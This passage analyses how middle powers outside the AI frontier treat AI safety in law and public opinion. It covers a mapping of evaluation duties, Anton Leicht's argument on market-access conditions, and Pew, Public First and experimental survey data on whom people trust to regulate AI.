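Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest measure of how middle powers treat AI safety in law. They examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, as of 30 July 2026. For each, they recorded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and noted where a provision was definitely missing. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required a model's developer to evaluate it.

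The states outside the EU hardly differ on whether someone must test a frontier model, which is the question closest to a company's safety framework. Their rules for using AI within their borders vary more. A few comparisons help show why, although no two states differ in only one respect.

| Comparison | Similar in | Different in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE before and after 2023 | Wealth, government, ambitions | Reliance on the United States | Moved closer to American security standards afterwards |
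| India and Brazil | Capability, need for foreign chips | Nuclear history, software exports | India prefers voluntary rules; Brazil is working on a law |
| South Korea and Singapore | Technology, ties to both superpowers | Industry, alliance with the United States | South Korea has a binding law; Singapore offers voluntary testing tools |
| Kenya and Nigeria | Capability, British colonial past | Kenya's seat in the network of AI safety institutes | Both are drafting strict duties for providers |

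The UAE offers the best evidence that dependence matters, because comparing the same country at different times holds most other things constant. However, the changes were in its choice of suppliers and its security standards. Dependence on American chips does not seem to decide how strictly a state regulates AI at home, since India, Brazil and South Korea all need them and have chosen different kinds of rules.

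An alliance with the United States does not determine how a state responds either. Japan and South Korea are both American allies with strong chip industries, but Japan's AI Promotion Act mainly guides companies, while South Korea's law imposes duties. Allies can also distrust American control. President Macron said in 2025 that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", and a Canadian government paper that year raised concerns about Canada's data sovereignty.

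India's large software industry explains its caution more simply than its nuclear history does, because the country could lose foreign clients if rules slow the use of AI. Indian officials also talk about access and growth when they explain their AI policy. India spent decades under restrictions on nuclear trade, whereas Brazil gave up its nuclear ambitions and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India's nuclear history is the weaker explanation unless its officials start citing it in negotiations.

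Colonial memory more clearly affects what people want from a model than what they want from a safety rule. The Dokdo episode became an argument for Korean models, but South Korea still passed a binding AI law. Kenya and Nigeria, both former colonies, are drafting strict rules, which one would not expect if a colonial past made states reject regulation.

Domestic industry probably explains more. Singapore is strong in data centres, software and standards, so it can change partners fairly easily and offer its testing tools to everyone. South Korea has factories it cannot move. Tran uses this difference to explain why Singapore can engage early while South Korea waits. The difference explains their laws less well, because South Korea, which has more at stake, adopted the stricter law.

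A state's capability affects what it can enforce more than what it attempts. Rwanda has about three data centres but adopted Africa's first national AI policy in 2023. Ghana, where the share of people online is more than twice Rwanda's, did not publish its strategy until 2026.

Comparing Kenya and Nigeria shows no obvious effect from having a role in drafting international rules, although the network Kenya belongs to tests models and does not write laws. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a more direct test. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and none African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in 2025, after the text was final. Kenya and Nigeria may be writing their own rules partly because of such exclusion, as Acharya's theory of norm subsidiarity would predict. But they would need rules for the AI systems on their markets even without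 the treaty.

### Can middle powers steer the frontier?

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that states outside the frontier cannot control how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that safety advocates should stop asking these states to try. The main alternative is for them to make market access conditional on safety, so that a company would have to test or change its models before selling in Europe or Brazil.

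Leicht accepts that such a condition can affect how models are developed, because building a separate model for each market is impractical. He objects on political grounds, because a company that finds a rule burdensome can ask the US government for help, and European governments have to fear retaliation. He thinks this kind of regulation worked best when few politicians paid attention and officials could settle the details quietly, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He also points to repeated delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act, though he calls its code of practice an effective tool for carrying out the safety provisions.

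The technical premise that Leicht concedes is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, which would leave everyone else no safer. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so it is cheaper for a company that has signed to follow them worldwide. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for frontier models. Training a model to refuse to help with a pathogen is part of building it, and a company has little reason to undo that work for customers in Kenya, though a duty to publish a risk assessment is easier to confine to one market.

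Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for AI's effects by strengthening their defences against misuse and protecting their economies. A country whose workers lose their jobs to American AI systems cannot easily tax the American companies that profit. He adds that safety advocates lose credibility at home when they ask a government to use its limited influence on a global cause. India's government already follows much of this advice without having to give up on safety.

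But the two approaches compete less than Leicht suggests. A health ministry that wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks needs to know what new models can do, and the government could require companies to tell it as a condition of market access. Leicht's point about limited money and staff is more convincing for advocacy groups than for a government the size of Brazil's.

Some advocates want to go much further. As Leicht describes it, a paper by the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI outlines how middle powers could force the United States to stop, including by threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He rejects this as unworkable because each participant would gain from defecting. States in the chip supply chain have less extreme leverage, but Leicht expects that using it would ruin their economies. Brookings also advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not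 to treat their supplies as a weapon, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

In the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, middle powers outside the EU have not imposed binding evaluation duties on developers. This could be because they lack the power or because they have never seriously tried, so the mapping does not settle the dispute. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample lack the authority to act on what they find, but a government could grant that authority without waiting for a treaty.

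A real test of Leicht's view would come if the European Commission required a frontier company to change a model and the US government objected. If the company changed the model for all its customers, Leicht would be wrong about Europe. He could still be right about Kenya, because a company can do without Kenyan customers much more easily than European ones.

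## What surveys and interviews find

Kenya's government is drafting strict duties for AI providers. Yet slightly more Kenyans trust the United States and China to regulate AI than trust their own country, according to *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

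Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The first four columns below show the percentage who answered "a lot" or "some". The other options were "not too much", "not at all" and "not sure".

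| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 32 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 | 35 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 | 43 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 | 28 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 | 27 |
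| Türkiye | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 | 25 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 | 21 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 | 11 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 8 |

The first nine countries are middle-income. Their median trust in the United States is 50 percent, compared with 35 percent in the fifteen richer countries Pew surveyed outside America. For China, the medians are 39 and 22 percent. Only the EU is trusted more in the richer countries, where its median is 54 percent, compared with 42 percent in the middle-income ones. So distrust of American regulators is, if anything, more common in rich countries, many of them American allies, than in poorer ones.

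An individual country's income doesn't reliably predict how much its people trust the United States, though. Mexicans and Turks trust it about as little as the French do, while Nigerians trust it more than anyone else in the survey. The survey method may also have affected the comparison. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but by telephone in most of the richer ones, and people may be more polite about foreign powers in person.

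Many respondents also knew very little about AI. In India, only 46 percent had heard even a little about it, but 89 percent trusted their country to regulate it, so at least 43 percent trusted it to regulate something they had not reported hearing of. Poushter and colleagues found that trust closely followed people's general opinion of each power. In Türkiye, 57 percent of those who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12 percent of those who did not. The answers are probably better evidence of a country's reputation than of what people think about any rule.

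The wording also leaves unclear whom the regulator would regulate. Someone in Nairobi who trusts the United States as a regulator may think Washington can control American companies but not want American rules in Kenya.

### Newer polls

General opinion has since shifted toward China. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) reports that more people in three dozen countries also have confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. If trust on AI still follows general opinion, America's figures have probably fallen relative to China's. Pew finished its interviews on 13 May 2026, a month before the June order on Anthropic's models, so the results can't show the order's effect.

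Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that Americans had the lowest trust in their own government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31 percent, compared with 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia. Pew had found 44 percent among Americans and lower figures in several other countries, including Greece and Brazil. The two surveys covered different countries and asked somewhat different questions, so any single percentage is weak evidence. Both found that Indonesians had high trust in their own government.

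Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI models, not about regulators. The countries included Vietnam, Singapore, Nigeria, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). In eleven of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most people who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so stated distrust is a poor predictor of what people do, and perhaps of what governments do.

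Neither Pew nor Public First asked whether people trusted companies to write the rules. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) included technology firms, but only in the United States and China. In both countries people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with companies and the EU in between.

### Experiments that change a rule's author

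A poll cannot easily separate distrust of an author from dislike of what the author proposes. An experiment can, by varying the two independently.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment from December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose repeatedly between two invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal had a randomly chosen aim (people's safety or innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international), so the proposals attributed to firms and those attributed to governments were alike on average in everything else.

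Across all countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The gap between government and company authors was only about 3 points. Both figures understate the preference, because in about 43 percent of pairs the two proposals had the same aim, or the same author, and the choice could not depend on it. If q is the share choosing safety when the two aims differ, then

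0.57 × (2q − 1) = 0.12, or q ≈ 0.61.

So respondents favored safety over innovation by about 61 to 39. By the same calculation, they favored a government author over a company by only about 53 to 47.

Even that small preference came only from respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this pattern with earlier research showing that people turn to non-state bodies where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. These results are evidence against the assumption that the public in developing countries would reject a rule because a company wrote it. However, respondents were not told which country the firms came from, so a Brazilian may have imagined a Brazilian firm.

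Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and American respondents had no clear preference. This pattern fits the complaints of smaller states at the UN.

An earlier experiment, reported in Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, did vary who led the drafting. Between June and August 2024, the researchers showed 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China pairs of proposals for international AI governance, led by the United States, China, the EU, the UN, or India and Brazil together. The proposals also differed in the number of participating countries, enforcement and topic. People in all six countries preferred the UN as leader. Its broad membership can't be the whole reason,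 because the proposals stated separately how many countries would take part. The results are preliminary, and India is the only developing country in the sample apart from China.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Neither experiment names a company such as OpenAI, and there seems to be no published experiment that shows people a company's safety rule and changes only the named author. In a simple version, researchers could show two random groups of Kenyans a rule that a developer may not release a model able to help amateurs make a pathogen until its safeguards have passed a test. They would tell one group that OpenAI wrote the rule and the other that the UN's member states did. If 70 percent supported the UN version and 55 percent the company's, the 15-point difference would measure distrust of the company relative to the UN.

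The text would have to specify who runs the test and who enforces the rule. Otherwise people might assume that OpenAI would check itself and the UN would send inspectors, and the researchers would be measuring opinions about enforcement.

The experiment would be much more useful if it tested a second rule. Other groups could read about a quota on advanced chips, again attributed to different authors. If Kenyans simply disliked OpenAI, naming it as the author should reduce support for both rules by about the same amount. If they thought authors used such rules for their own advantage, naming OpenAI should reduce support more for the quota, because the quota could hold Kenya back and OpenAI would gain from that.

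Researchers could run this experiment on the public fairly cheaply, but officials are harder to recruit. When support is near half, the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(0.5 / n),

where n is the number of people in each group. About 1,570 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 5 points. With 100 officials per group, only a difference of about 20 points would show up reliably. Ministries in small states may not have 100 people who work on AI, so interviews will probably remain the main way to study them.

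### What experts and practitioners report

On 17 June 2026, five days after the American order against Anthropic's models, the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held a workshop on what countries want from AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, combines the discussion with the two institutions' own research. The participants were experts from civil society, industry and academia. The summary does not name them, explain how the organisers chose them, or list government officials among them. It is therefore evidence of what a group convened by two American institutions thinks other countries want.

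The organisers conclude that governments pursue sovereign AI mainly to manage their dependence on foreign suppliers and to get systems suited to local needs. Rogue agents, biological weapons and large cyberattacks have seldom been central to debates about sovereign AI. Poorer countries more readily recognise the danger that AI will displace informal workers or make their labour less valuable in international supply chains. The order of 12 June mainly caused alarm abroad that Washington held a "kill switch", though it could have drawn attention to dangerous capabilities.

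The participants discussed a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. It seems most workable for states with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. The organisers doubt that other governments would believe the guarantee, since many do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner. A state could use its leverage instead, but perhaps only once, because its suppliers would then look for alternatives.

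Their finding about risk seems to conflict with the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, in which Brazilians, South Africans and, less strongly, Indians put safety before innovation. But the proposals in that experiment were worded in terms of "people's safety against AI harms", and a respondent could easily have been thinking of a lost job or a wrongful arrest. People may want safety rules without worrying about the same dangers as the frontier companies. When Gallego and colleagues asked about specific concerns, people mentioned autonomous weapons and job losses most.

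For *AI and the Global South*, the aid organisation CARE International and the consultancy Accenture gathered the views of multinational technology companies and of civil society organisations in twelve countries on four continents. CARE says communities in the Global South are often excluded from critical conversations and decisions about AI. Groups that speak for such communities have good reason to notice exclusion, though they also have some reason to emphasise it. They can describe its effects in detail, but they can't tell us how common the complaint is among people who belong to no organisation.

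In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) examine how scholars and practitioners in AI ethics use the term "Global South". They urge researchers to study specific regions and communities instead of relying on such labels, and they criticise funding structures that keep the United States at the centre of research. If an American foundation pays for interviews in Nairobi, the interviewees may well be mainly Kenyans who already know such foundations.

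### Why publics, experts and governments disagree

In Pew's survey, 64 percent of Indians trusted the United States to regulate AI. A year later, an Indian official asked Washington for a promise not to cut off access. These positions are compatible because Pew's respondents were mostly judging a country's reputation, whereas governments deal with particular suppliers and contracts and have to plan for the possibility that their trust is misplaced.

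Officials also tend to come from a different social background than the general public. In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less than others about putting safety first, and more strongly preferred governments to companies as authors. If officials resemble this group, they may object to a company's framework that the public would accept, and worry less than the public about moving too fast.

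AI researchers also differ from the American public in how much they trust the UN. On a scale from 0 to 3, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found average trust of 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public. An expert workshop may therefore make UN-led rules look more popular than they are, at least in the United States.

A government can also ignore its public's preferences. Americans in the seven-country experiment strongly preferred safety to innovation, while their president rejected most restrictions on AI.

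### Missing countries and questions

The most serious gap in Pew's AI survey is the Gulf. The survey covered no Arab country, so it can't show how people in the UAE or Saudi Arabia see American regulators. It also left out the world's poorest states. Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, and we can't infer from their answers what people think in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose foreign minister complained to the Security Council about norms made elsewhere. Small island states such as Barbados are missing too.

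The poorest countries may differ from middle-income ones. The Carnegie Endowment cites a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI itself was highest in lower-income countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and much lower in India (19 percent) and Nigeria (24 percent). Opinion may have changed after ChatGPT appeared, but the two surveys also differed in their questions and countries.

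The online experiments also miss people within each country who are offline or unwilling to join a panel. Matching the sample to the population by age, gender and education does not add people without internet access. In South Africa and India, those people may know the least about AI and depend the most on a government clinic or welfare office that adopts it.

Hardly anyone has asked about frontier models in particular. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked what kinds of institution people would trust to oversee the most powerful AI systems, but they surveyed only Americans, 2,000 adults in all. Repeated surveys are also scarce, as Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* points out. Pew could learn a good deal by asking Indians its 2025 question again, now that they have lost access to American models once.
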